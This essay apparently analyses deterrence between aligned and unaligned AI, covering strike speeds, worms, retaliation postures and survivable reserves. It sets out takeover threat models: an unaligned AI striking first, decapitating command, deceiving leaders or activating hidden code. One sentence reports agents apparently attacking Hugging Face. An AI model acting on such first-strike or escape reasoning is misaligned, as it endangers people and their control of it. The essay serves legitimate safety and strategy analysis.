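# Attack speed, launch on warning and automated retaliation in deterrence between aligned and unaligned AI

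## Why human-aligned AI might need a deterrent

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with a loss greater than its gain from attacking. The theory and its basic terms come from nuclear strategy. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable the other side's ability to retaliate. It can target the weapons, or it can target the people who can order retaliation and their links to the forces. Strategists call this second approach decapitation. A second strike is retaliation with whatever survives a first strike. If a second strike looks likely enough and painful enough, a first strike is not worth attempting.

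The same reasoning could one day apply between AI systems. Some might do what the humans they serve want (aligned AI), while others might pursue goals of their own that humans do not share (unaligned AI). The aligned side could keep an aligned reserve of AI systems, computing hardware and means of retaliation that would survive an attack on its main forces, and threaten to use it against something the unaligned AI values. Hardly anyone has written about whether such a threat would work against an opponent able to attack at machine speed. The closest literature is about nuclear weapons, but an AI system has no population or capital city, so applying that literature's conclusions to AI is always an inference.

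Experts disagree about how likely this situation is to arise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. According to the same paper, experts also disagree about whether people would notice a misaligned AI before it was in control.

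### The strategy-stealing assumption

One argument suggests that aligned AI could manage without a deterrent. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed, as a plausible default, the "strategy-stealing assumption" that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if humans can decide later how to use it, which matters because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. "Stealing" a strategy here means that the aligned AI looks for good plans in the same way as the unaligned AI, but humans get the resulting influence.

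Christiano takes the argument for this from Jessica Taylor, and it rests on symmetry. If unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%, the humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If each group is also as good as the AI at acquiring influence, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, which leaves humans with 99% of the total. If that is right, a human majority can keep its share without threats by matching whatever the minority does. An unaligned AI would also gain little by turning to force, since the majority could use force too, with far more resources.

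Christiano then lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Most involve matters such as persuasion, institutions and the drift of values over generations. Three concern destruction, and these make deterrence relevant again.

One is human fragility. People want to stay alive, and an AI that serves them needs them alive to say what they want. An AI that cares only about paperclips (the stock example of a goal no human shares) doesn't need people to survive, so it can gain an advantage over humans by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems they live on. Christiano thinks that, as a last resort, people could be put into some form of storage and revived later. He grants that most people would hate a world in which that became necessary, but he thinks it almost certainly won't.

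Another problem is what Christiano calls value-sensitive bargaining. Suppose 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't copy this threat, presumably because it would be threatening to destroy what it already mostly owns. Christiano has no strong view on how severe the problem is, though he says he could imagine it being "a big deal".

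Christiano is less worried about recklessness. Agents that do not care whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous strategies that cautious agents must avoid, including commitments that help in bargaining but put part of the future at risk. He doubts that this matters much overall, because causing extinction by accident is much harder than causing it on purpose. A commenter pointed out that the list then omitted deliberate extinction. Christiano agreed that agents who want a barren universe have an advantage, and that this might deserve its own entry. It is the worst case for deterrence, because an agent that wants everything destroyed has nothing that anyone can threaten.

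Other commenters challenged the assumption on timing. Suppose the unaligned AI's best plan is a single unblockable first strike that kills nearly everyone. To copy this plan, humans would have to destroy the AI with overwhelming force before it struck, which they could do only if they knew it existed. The AI would presumably hide until it struck, and afterwards nobody would be left to copy its plan. One of these commenters thought that a hidden group with even 0.25% of the world's resources would probably win this way, but gave no calculation to support the figure.

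The reply was that the assumption holds only that an equally good strategy exists, which the humans could find for themselves without watching and imitating the opponent. That is correct but does not help much here, because the equally good strategy is to strike first. A side that cannot find its opponent, or that refuses to attack on suspicion, cannot really use that strategy. It can, however, act in advance to ensure that a strike against it would not be worthwhile.

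### Blocking the attack instead

Aligned AI would not need a deterrent if it could reliably stop an attack. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that in many scenarios good AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with broad abilities at or above the human level) would fail to defend against bad ones. This is partly because attacking is easier than defending, and partly because people would not trust the good AGIs enough to let them do what defence requires. He does not expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society to solve the problem.

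A forum post, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, is more hopeful about defence in several imperfect layers, but it also leaves open the possibility that an existential threat would remain in a world of many AI systems even after researchers had solved alignment. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a danger that comes from people, in which the number of AGIs able to improve themselves grows until somebody tells one of them to hide, get stronger and take over. That attacker would be a human with an obedient AI, and strategists did at least design deterrence for human opponents.

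These works give an aligned side reason to want a fallback in case its defences fail, though none of them shows that offence must win.

### What an unaligned AI could lose

To deter an opponent, one has to be able to hurt it. Christiano notes in passing that unaligned AI may be fragile too, because it depends on a great deal of complex infrastructure. He leaves open whether this is a larger or smaller liability than humans' dependence on ecosystems. Whatever an unaligned AI wants, it probably needs chips, electricity and somewhere to run in order to get it, and an aligned reserve could deter it by threatening those things.

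Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a similar deterrence regime for states, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Their argument depends on AI projects being easy to sabotage. The parallel is only partial, because this sabotage comes before the rival has succeeded and its targets belong to governments that people know how to find and talk to. A reserve would retaliate after an attack, against an opponent that may have been preparing for retaliation.

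The opponent may depend on people as well as hardware, though this dependence would presumably shrink as machines took over the work. While it lasted, humans would keep some bargaining power, and an unaligned AI that killed the people who run its power stations would harm itself. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines the view that AI will go on depending on what humans supply, and concludes that such an arrangement is unstable when one side is more capable than the other.

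A more basic doubt is whether a rogue AI could be deterred at all. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory write that a rogue AI would have motivations unlike those of the states and human groups that defence planners prepare for, and that it "might be impossible to deter or threaten". But an AI that wants to continue existing, or wants a future full of some particular thing, has something to lose. It would have less to lose if it had copied itself to places the reserve could not reach. The case for a deterrent therefore applies to only some of the unaligned AIs that might exist, and humans may not be able to tell beforehand which kind they face.

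### When a threat deters

Let G be what the attacker gains by attacking, compared with leaving things as they are. Let D be its loss if retaliation comes, and q its own estimate of the chance that retaliation does come. The threat deters the attack when

q × D > G

If G = 100 and D = 150, to use purely illustrative numbers, an attacker certain of retaliation would expect to lose 150 to gain 100, so it would not attack. If it thought there was only a 50% chance of retaliation, it would expect to lose 75 and would attack. To deter it, q must exceed 100/150, or about 0.67.

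Because q is the attacker's estimate, a reserve cannot deter an attacker that doesn't know about it. Generous and colleagues list a related way that deterrence can fail, in which an attacker expects to remain anonymous and so has little fear of retaliation.

The condition assumes that the attacker keeps its gain even if retaliation follows. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear standoff differently. There the attacker collects the prize V only if its first strike disarms the other side, which happens with probability π; otherwise it suffers D, and it pays a cost I in either case. The prize at which it becomes indifferent is

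V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

With I set to zero, every failure to disarm treated as certain retaliation, and the same values of 100 and 150, the chance of retaliation has to exceed only 0.4, because an attacker that suffers retaliation also loses its prize. Which version fits depends on the AI's goals. The defender has to do more to meet the simpler condition, so it is safer to plan with.

The same paper argues that a race to build AGI has no equivalent of a second strike, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. That argument concerns rival developers, one of whom wins with an AGI aligned to itself, but it also applies to an unaligned AI with a large enough lead. As π approaches 1, the chance of retaliation approaches zero, and then no value of D is large enough to deter an attack.

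Passing the threshold narrowly would not be very reassuring either. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, written at the RAND Corporation, treated deterrence as a comparison between two options, Wait and Strike, and held that the size of the gap between them matters as well as its sign. The further Strike falls below Wait, the more error, bad news and insubordination the arrangement can absorb. He also pointed out that waiting has a risk of its own, namely that the other side strikes first. Call the attacker's estimate of that risk r, and its loss if it happens L. In the notation above, and with the payoff of continued peace set at zero, his condition becomes

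q × D − G > r × L

Suppose, again for illustration, that q = 0.8 and L = 200. The left side is 120 − 100 = 20, so the attacker holds back only while r, the probability it assigns to an imminent human attack, is below 0.1. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. If the reserve becomes more vulnerable and q falls to 0.7, the left side falls to 5 and the critical risk falls to 0.025. The simple condition still holds, but the attacker would now strike if it saw a one-in-forty chance that the humans were about to attack. Ellsberg thought vulnerable retaliatory forces undesirable for this reason, since any warning system occasionally produces ambiguous signs.

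An unaligned AI might have reason to suspect that humans will strike first. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* draws on conflict theory to argue that nobody can rely on a promise from the side gaining strength, because it will later be strong enough to break it, so the side losing strength may do better to move early. If AI is gaining strength, humans are the side with that incentive, and an AI that understood the argument could expect them to act on it. Both sides might then have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns.

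### Four postures

So far q has been a single number, but it depends on at least two things. The means of retaliation have to survive, and then someone or something has to use them. Suppose the attacker puts the chance of survival at 0.9 and the chance of use, given survival, at 0.7. Then q = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is below the 0.67 needed to deter. Making either survival certain (q = 0.7) or use certain (q = 0.9) would raise q above that threshold.

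Nuclear planners have worked with several arrangements for deciding when to retaliate and who decides. Four of them matter here.

- Ride-out: the defender absorbs the attack first and retaliates, if at all, with what survives.
- Launch on warning: the defender retaliates because its sensors report an attack, before anyone has confirmed the effects.
- Predelegation: leaders give subordinates the authority in advance to retaliate under stated conditions. In an aligned reserve the subordinates could themselves be AI systems.
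- Dead hand: a system orders or permits retaliation when its usual commanders fall silent and signs of attack are present. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system to help do this.

Ride-out leaves both parts of q vulnerable. The strike may destroy the reserve, and even if the reserve survives, the survivors may see no point in retaliating once the harm is done. Launch on warning avoids the survival problem by using the forces before the attacker can destroy them. Predelegation and the dead hand address decapitation, and a dead hand that needs no human approval also removes the chance that a person declines at the last moment.

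A very fast first strike makes all of this harder, because it could be over before anyone had decided how to respond. An aligned reserve might then have to retaliate on warning, or automatically, for its threat to deter. Either policy could push q back above the threshold, but either could also make the reserve retaliate for an attack that never happened. An automatic system might do so under a commitment that its makers could no longer cancel.

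## How fast an AI-run first strike could be

The length of a first strike means little until one compares it with how quickly the defender can respond. A defender that wants to retaliate before it loses its forces must notice the attack, work out what it is, send an order and carry that order out. Whatever time remains is available for deciding:

decision time = time the attack needs to disarm the defender − (detection + assessment + transmission + execution)

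A first strike is timed until the defender can no longer retaliate effectively, which may be long after the first damage. If an attacker destroys half of the defender's reserve in one second but needs a week to find the other half, disarming the defender takes a week.

If an attack is too fast, people can't decide to retaliate before their forces are destroyed. An automatic response saves the time they would spend deciding, but a machine still has to detect the attack, judge that it is one, send the launch order and carry it out. If the attack takes less time than those steps, automatic retaliation also comes too late, and only forces that survive the attack can retaliate.

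### The sum for nuclear missiles

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) divides the American warning system into a data-gathering stage and a decision stage. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor, and radars determine the missile's course and where it will land. Officers then assess the reports in up to three increasingly serious conferences, all of which use up flight time.

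A land-based missile takes under 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, according to Brown, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The American launch process takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for missiles on submarines. That leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for everything else, including time for warning crews to identify the attack and for commanders to explain the options to the president. Brown cites a 2012 estimate by a commission of the disarmament group Global Zero that the president would have twelve minutes at most.

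Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, counts back from impact, using figures from Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command. Leaders would have about 20 minutes between a briefing from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, and the arrival of the warheads. Sending the orders and firing the missiles would take five to ten of those minutes, which leaves perhaps ten. If the flight lasts 30 minutes, detection and assessment must have taken about ten, so the full sum at its cautious end is

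30 − 10 (detection and assessment) − 10 (transmission and execution) = 10 minutes

Much of this time comes from better sensors. According to Blair, the early-warning satellites of the 1970s added about 15 minutes to American warning of a land-based missile attack. Without them, the same calculation would give about −5 minutes, even though the missiles' flight time would be the same.

A submarine near the coast can again leave the defenders too little time. Ford gives no flight time for its missiles, but if one took 15 minutes, for illustration, the sum would again come to −5 unless the defenders hurried the earlier steps. Slow execution has the same effect, though warning that comes too late for retaliation can still help forces survive. By Blair's account, Soviet mobile missiles needed perhaps an hour or more to prepare for launch, so their crews were expected to scatter when warned and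 get ready to fire afterwards.

These calculations cover silos and command posts, whose locations are known. Submarines at sea are much harder to destroy. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that an attacker has to detect a submarine, identify it, pinpoint its position and bring a weapon within range, which can take hours or even days. To disarm a whole fleet, the attacker would have to do this to every boat at nearly the same time. The president's ten or twelve minutes are therefore the time before an attack destroys some of the forces and might kill the president. According to Brown, planners came to worry less about losing all their weapons and more about decapitation. An aligned reserve would also be vulnerable to decapitation if only a few people or systems could order its machines to act, even if the machines were scattered.

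### Four things that "machine speed" can mean

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, predicted that algorithms would push armed conflict to "machine speed", a phrase Horowitz and colleagues also use. The phrase can refer to how fast an attacker thinks, how long it prepares without being seen, how long the strike takes once it begins, or how soon the defender notices. An attacker can be fast in one of these ways and slow in the others.

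Faster thinking, which gets the most attention, would not shorten the time a defender has to respond after launch. An AI might plan in an hour what would take a military staff a month, and it could change targets during the attack as the defender moved, but its missiles would take just as long to arrive as those launched by humans.

An attacker can spend months mapping networks or moving weapons into place without giving the defender any decision time, as long as the defender does not detect these preparations before the strike.

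The time a defender has to respond is the length of the strike minus the time the defender takes to notice it. A short strike that the defender notices at once may therefore leave more time than a long one that it mistakes for a series of equipment faults.

The worst case for the defender is a long, hidden preparation followed by a short strike that the defender notices late. A patient human group could do this too, but an AI could probably also prepare in many places at once without involving anyone who might reveal the plan.

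### Attacks on software

The best measurements of how fast code can spread come from the Slammer worm, which copied itself between computers through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It appeared on 25 January 2003, when a patch for the flaw already existed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in about sixteen doublings, or a little over two minutes. The number of machines infected by Code Red, a 2001 worm, doubled every 37 minutes.

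Slammer was fast because the whole worm fitted into one small packet of data and needed no reply from its target. An infected machine could send copies to random addresses as quickly as its connection allowed. After about three minutes the worm was making more than 55 million attempts a second and had begun to overload the networks it was using, which slowed it down.

Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that system administrators could not conceivably respond to a threat this fast and that defences would have to be automatic. Slammer was also easy to notice because it flooded networks. They estimated that if it had stopped after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and the infected machines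 could have stayed dormant until their controller wanted to use them.

An attacker that already knows which machines are vulnerable has no need to guess addresses. Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004), in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, simulated a worm that carries a list of targets, which its author might have gathered beforehand by stealthy scanning. One well-connected machine sends the worm to 9,260 others, and each of those sends it to 107 more, for about a million in total. Their figures give a rough breakdown of the time:

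- The first machine sends 9,260 packets at about 118,000 a second, which takes 0.08 seconds.
- Each intermediate machine sends 107 packets at about 2,700 a second, which takes 0.04 seconds.
- The packets cross the internet twice, at an average of 0.103 seconds a crossing, which takes 0.21 seconds.

This comes to about a third of a second, and nearly two thirds of that is travel time. Real connections vary, so the full simulation was slower, infecting 95% of the million machines in 510 milliseconds and 99% in 1.2 seconds. Nicol (2006), in *Top speed of flash worms revisited*, pointed out that the result depends on finding high-bandwidth machines, but also found that better packet scheduling would make the worm nearly twice as fast. As of 2004, nobody had reported such a worm outside a simulation. The bandwidth figures are now old, but the travel times should have changed less, because signals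 still have to cross the same distances.

The design has weaknesses. Networks change, so the list of targets goes out of date, and if a machine near the start of the chain turns out not to be vulnerable, the machines it was meant to infect are spared. The fastest version is also the easiest for automatic defences to contain. To avoid them, the worm would have to spread more slowly, through longer chains in which each machine infects fewer others. Defensive systems have to compare reports from several sites to recognise the worm, and Staniford and colleagues found that it would spread faster than they could do this unless the network delayed some traffic in case it was an attack. A defender can therefore gain time to decide by slowing its own network, but this makes the network worse for everyone who uses it.

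Infecting a machine is also different from disarming a reserve. Both worms spread only among machines with one particular flaw. If every part of an aligned reserve ran the same software, a single flaw could expose all of it at once, a common-mode failure, and half a second might be a fair guess at the time available. A worm using that flaw would not reach machines with different software or no network connection. The attacker would then have to break into several kinds of system separately, which is slower. The attack on the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, which OpenAI thinks its own agents probably carried out, ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. That is a single case and the agents were not trying to disarm anyone, so it does not establish a minimum time for a disarming attack.

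### Missiles, drones, pathogens and sabotage

How long a physical attack takes depends more on distance than on calculation. Horowitz and colleagues work through the extreme case of Status-6, a Russian nuclear torpedo with a reported top speed of 70 knots. It would take about 57 hours to reach New York from Bear Island, on the edge of the Barents Sea, about 41 hours from the Denmark Strait, and about 10.5 hours from Bermuda. A more intelligent guidance system would barely change these times. An AI attacker could likewise strike faster by moving weapons close to their targets beforehand, though this gives the defender more chances to discover the preparation.

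Drones also have to cover the distance to their targets, and their batteries or fuel restrict how far and how fast they can go. Horowitz and colleagues point out that battery-powered underwater drones must keep returning to base, while gliders that draw energy from the sea can stay out for much longer but are too slow to follow a submarine. Small flying drones might reach a data centre in minutes if the attacker had already got them close to it, though that figure is a guess.

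Finding targets faster could save an attacker more time than using a faster weapon. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two scholars of nuclear strategy, argue that robotics and AI could allow an attacker to track mobile missiles in real time and destroy them. Horowitz and colleagues doubt it. The argument relies partly on surveillance aircraft and on satellites that pass overhead every 24 minutes, while the other side hides its launchers and interferes with the sensors. The attacker must also find every launcher, since one surviving nuclear weapon could destroy a city. Horowitz and colleagues judged what AI could do in 2019, and that judgement is now the weaker part of their case. A stronger objection is that a weapon takes time to reach a moving target. It is less clear that an aligned reserve could deter an attack with a single survivor, because one surviving computer may not be able to threaten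 anything that matters.

An attack with an engineered pathogen would probably last days or weeks, because an infection takes time to make people ill and more time to spread between them. It would not damage any hardware, and would disarm a reserve only if the reserve depended on people to run it or to authorise retaliation. The defender might have plenty of time and still not know what was happening or who was responsible. Generous and colleagues list biological weapons with long latencies, along with sophisticated cyber-attacks, among the weapons whose origins AI could make very hard to trace.

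Sabotage of power or communications can start almost instantly. A data centre that loses outside power can run on batteries and generators until the fuel is gone, probably for hours or days. But if a reserve loses its communications, it may keep all its forces and have no way to order their use. Brown notes that nuclear explosions could disrupt cables, radio and satellite links together, and that an attacker would probably make the command network a priority. Cutting the links could therefore end the time available to decide whether to retaliate long before the attack destroyed the forces.

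An attacker is likely to combine several of these methods, and the slow ones can alert the defender to the attack. If part of a reserve can be destroyed only by missiles, satellites may detect the launch many minutes before impact, however quickly a worm disables the rest. Delaying the worm until the missiles were about to land would not prevent that warning.

### Does AI compress decision time?

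Horowitz and colleagues find that automation can speed up conventional war until leaders have less time to think. In nuclear operations, however, it can give leaders longer to weigh ambiguous information by identifying threats sooner and passing orders along more quickly. For example, the United States and Russia can reportedly retarget their missiles in ten seconds.

Faster sensing helps people most against slow attacks, where they already had some time to decide, and hardly at all against the fastest. In the missile example, detection, assessment, transmission and execution took 20 of the 30 minutes. If automation halved that, the time for deciding would double from 10 minutes to 20. In the flash-worm example, a defender that reduced all four steps to zero would still have only half a second to decide. Horowitz and colleagues also warn that fewer steps before a launch can mean fewer safeguards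 against a mistake. Generous and colleagues expect governments with advanced AI to be able to make decisions in real time, but this means letting AI do some of the deciding as well as the sensing.

AI saves an attacker time on tasks limited by calculation or coordination. It could find flaws in software, choose targets and coordinate thousands of separate actions, but it cannot make a warhead fall faster or an infection develop sooner. The claim that AI shortens decision time is therefore strongest for attacks on software and weakest for attacks that require moving heavy objects.

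Hidden preparation is a greater threat to warning than speed. Suppose an attacker spends a year placing malicious code throughout a reserve's computers and then activates all of it at once. The strike might last less than a second, and better sensors for detecting it would not help. Ford distinguishes tactical warning, which is evidence that an attack may be under way, from strategic warning, which is evidence that hostilities may be coming. Only something like strategic warning is useful against code already in place. The defender might have weeks to respond if it discovered the code but no time if it did not, so an average of the two would be misleading.

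Horowitz and colleagues think AI could help with the search by scanning far more data than human analysts can and picking out unusual activity. But nobody has a record of what precedes a surprise nuclear attack, so a system trained on past data could detect only that something was unusual. The same problem would apply to a first strike by an unaligned AI, which has also never happened.

Even mistaken beliefs about attack speed can do damage. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a state might put its forces on higher alert or delegate authority to launch if it thinks automation has made its deterrent vulnerable, even if it hasn't. The builders of an aligned reserve could make the same mistake if they assumed every kind of attack would take half a second.

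The table applies the subtraction to each kind of attack. Entries marked as guesses are inferred from the physical limits above, and no published figure supports them. The time an attack would leave an AI reserve is always an inference, even where the attack's duration has been measured or simulated.

| Blow | Likely duration | Likely warning | Decision time left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based nuclear missile, Russia to United States | Under 30 minutes | Satellites detect the launch | About 10 to 12 minutes | Published estimates from Brown and Ford |
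| Missile from a submarine close to the coast | Shorter | Satellites detect the launch | Perhaps none | Ford for "shorter"; the rest is a guess |
| Nuclear torpedo | 10.5 to 57 hours, depending on launch point | Possibly none, if nobody detects the launch | Hours if detected early, otherwise none | Duration calculated by Horowitz and colleagues from a reported speed; the rest is a guess |
| Hunting down a missile submarine | Hours or days | Uncertain; the crew may notice the pursuit | Hours, if the crew notices and can report it | Duration estimated by Horowitz and colleagues; the rest is a guess |
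| Worm that guesses addresses, like Slammer | 10 minutes to reach 90% of vulnerable machines | A flood of traffic within minutes | Too little for people | Spread measured by Moore and colleagues |
| Worm with a prepared target list | About half a second to reach 95% of a million machines | None in time for people | None | Spread simulated by Staniford and colleagues |
| Code hidden in the reserve beforehand | Under a second once activated | Only if someone finds it first | Weeks or nothing | Guess |
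| Drones released nearby | Minutes | Seconds to minutes | Little or none | Guess |
| Engineered pathogen | Days to weeks | Late, when people fall ill | Days, but with the attacker perhaps unknown | Guess |
| Cutting the power supply | Seconds to cut; hours or days until backups fail | Immediate | Hours or days | Guess |
| Cutting communications | Seconds | The loss itself | None, if orders depend on the links | Guess |

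## Whether a surviving reserve has to act quickly

Several of the attacks just described would end before the defender could decide whether to retaliate. That ruins a deterrent only if the defender cannot wait until afterward to decide. A defender whose forces survive can retaliate an hour or a month later, and an attacker who expects this has the same reason to hold back as one who expects an immediate reply. Speed therefore matters much more for forces that the attack would destroy than for forces that would survive it.

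Nuclear arsenals contain both weapons that may have to be fired quickly and weapons that can wait. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) points out that missile silos react faster than any other launcher and have the communications that are hardest to disrupt. But an attacker knows where they are, and an almost direct hit destroys them, so their owner is under pressure to fire the missiles before the attacker's warheads land. A missile submarine on patrol is harder to contact but much harder to find, so its crew can wait before firing.

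Britain keeps its whole nuclear force on submarines. If a commander judges that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, he opens a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described this procedure on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025. The commander does not need to read the letter within ten minutes, or even on the same day.

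Being able to wait also makes a force easier to protect, and this probably applies to computers too. An aligned reserve that must respond within a second has to keep its machines running and connected to its sensors, and those connections give hostile code a way in. A reserve that can wait a week could leave some machines switched off and unplugged, so that worms couldn't reach them and satellites couldn't detect their heat. No published study has tested this, but if it is right, designing a reserve to act quickly would make it more vulnerable, which would increase its need to act quickly.

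Something similar may happen with governments. Horowitz (2026) cautions that it is still early to judge, but thinks nuclear states confident in their second strike are less likely than states that doubt theirs to adopt AI in ways that could lead to escalation at machine speed.

### Four conditions for retaliation

Survival is only part of what a reserve needs. The earlier calculation divided q, the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation, into survival and use. Use can fail in several ways, so a fuller version is

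q = survival × connection × decision × reach

- Survival: enough of the reserve outlasts the attack to do serious harm.
- Connection: the people or systems entitled to order retaliation can still contact the reserve, or it has instructions that let it act alone.
- Decision: someone or something decides to retaliate.
- Reach: the reserve can still hurt something the attacker values.

Each term is the probability that one condition holds, given that the conditions listed before it hold. If all four are 0.9, q is about 0.66, just below the 0.67 it had to exceed to deter in the earlier example. An attacker could therefore defeat deterrence by moderately lowering several of these probabilities, without reducing any of them to zero.

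A fast attacker would try to reduce survival by hitting every site before any of them could move or disconnect. It could also break the connection between command and the surviving forces by killing leaders or cutting communication links. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, observe that the American president's sole authority to launch creates a single point of failure, at least until officials work out who is next in command. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, doubts that an attacker could silence a nuclear command permanently. It suggests that a decapitation strike would more likely suppress decisions for minutes or hours, which the attacker would use to hunt down the remaining forces. A reserve could wait out such an interruption if it can stay hidden for a week, but not if it can stay hidden for only an hour.

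Attacks on the decision to retaliate would work through deception and persuasion. The essay describes an attacker that takes what it wants in steps too small to provoke retaliation, or talks the defender's leaders out of responding. AI could also fake messages from people in the nuclear chain of command, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Waiting gives people time to verify messages through another channel and work out what has happened. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which a simulated National Security Council committee had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants had to assess what the attack meant for the country before recommending a response, which a real committee could hardly do in half a second. A separate difficulty is that survivors might not choose to retaliate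 once the harm was done.

Missile defence is the usual way for a state to reduce the reach of an enemy's surviving missiles, because it stops them from arriving. An unaligned AI could reduce their reach by leaving the places they are aimed at.

### Whether AI could undo a nuclear second strike

Submarines are the best existing example of a force that can wait. If advanced AI could find them, the argument for patience would be much weaker, and hidden computer sites would also seem less likely to stay hidden.

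Winter-Levy describes how AI might find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, from instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the earth's magnetic field, and from satellite radar that looks for wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could also patrol continuously. He doubts that this would be enough for a first strike. The search covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar almost completely, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. The defender can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses even one submarine has probably failed.

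The attacker would also have to destroy mobile launchers, silos and command posts at about the same time. AI could greatly reduce the area to search for mobile launchers, but the defender can cover roads with netting, build decoys or drive the launchers faster. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and would probably survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy and Lalwani regard cyberattacks on command networks as the most uncertain part of the problem and stress that no attacker could rehearse the whole operation. Goldstein and Salib are also unsure that AI could disarm a nuclear state, partly because the weapons are old, simple technology with no network connection. But they think AI might be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders.

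Pimpale accepts that a disarming strike has been infeasible but thinks the main obstacle was cost. He lists six things an attacker must do: suppress launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, stop any surviving missiles and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. By the mid-2030s, he argues, AI that does most of the intellectual work in aerospace could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side defending against missiles loses any spending race, but it would win if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival's missile price stayed the same. The same savings could pay for satellites that watch all the oceans with radar and with lasers that can detect submarines down to 200 metres.

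Much of this would take years to build, and rivals could watch it happen. Pimpale expects them to respond by building more launchers but to fall behind because each one costs them more. Winter-Levy is more worried about hidden advances. A state might suddenly become much better at analysing data it already collects, and its rivals might not find out. He is mainly concerned with whether AI improves faster than threatened states adapt. If it does, there may be periods when a first strike looks feasible.

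*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* falls between these views. It argues that a large technological lead could make a successful first strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. A nuclear deterrent would therefore give a country time to build a better one. China could probably use that time because it has its own AI industry. Russia has almost no ability to compete in AI, so it would eventually lose its position through economic decline even if nobody attacked it.

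The Modern War Institute expects AI to help those who hide as well as those who search, for example with underwater drones that imitate submarines. Any decisive lead might then be brief and hard to recognise. An attacker unsure whether its lead was real could be discouraged from striking first, but the uncertainty could also frighten the defender. A 2018 RAND report, described by Government Executive (2018), warned that even a modest improvement in AI's ability to combine data on missile locations could undermine a state's sense of security.

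On balance, the sceptics have the better case about submarines for now, because an attacker would have to succeed against all of them at once without a rehearsal. Their case applies only partly to an aligned reserve, because it relies on the sea to hide the submarines and on governments being cautious for fear of losing cities. A computer site on land lacks that concealment, and an unaligned AI may accept worse odds than a president would.

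RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States ride out the transition to AGI, during which rival states may race or fight because they expect whoever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It calls for a more resilient AI industry and better ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled forces, regardless of who leads the race. The strategy is meant to deter states and, despite its name, does not involve absorbing a rogue AI's first strike and then retaliating. A more resilient AI industry could still help a reserve survive such a strike.

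### Twenty hidden sites

Suppose an aligned reserve has twenty hidden sites, and an attack destroys each of them with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance of losing all twenty is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.122

so at least one survives with probability 0.878. Individually weak sites can add up to a fairly dependable reserve if their losses are independent.

Now suppose there is also a 30% chance of a common-mode failure that disables all twenty sites. The chance of a survivor falls to

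0.7 × 0.878 ≈ 0.61

This is below the required 0.67 even if connection, decision and reach are all certain. Doubling the reserve to forty sites raises the chance only to 0.69, and no number of sites can raise it above 0.70. Dividing the original twenty sites equally between two designs, each with an independent 30% chance of a disabling flaw, does slightly better than doubling, giving a chance of 0.70.

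However, one surviving site may not be enough to deter an unaligned AI. If the reserve needed at least three, the chance of enough sites surviving would be only 0.32, or 0.23 after allowing for a common-mode failure.

The 30% is illustrative, but copies of one AI model on similar hardware are prone to this kind of failure. They have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so an input that confuses or subverts one copy will probably work on the rest. Similar machines may also have the same faulty chip or firmware, and if they all take updates from one supplier, an attacker can corrupt them all at once through those updates.

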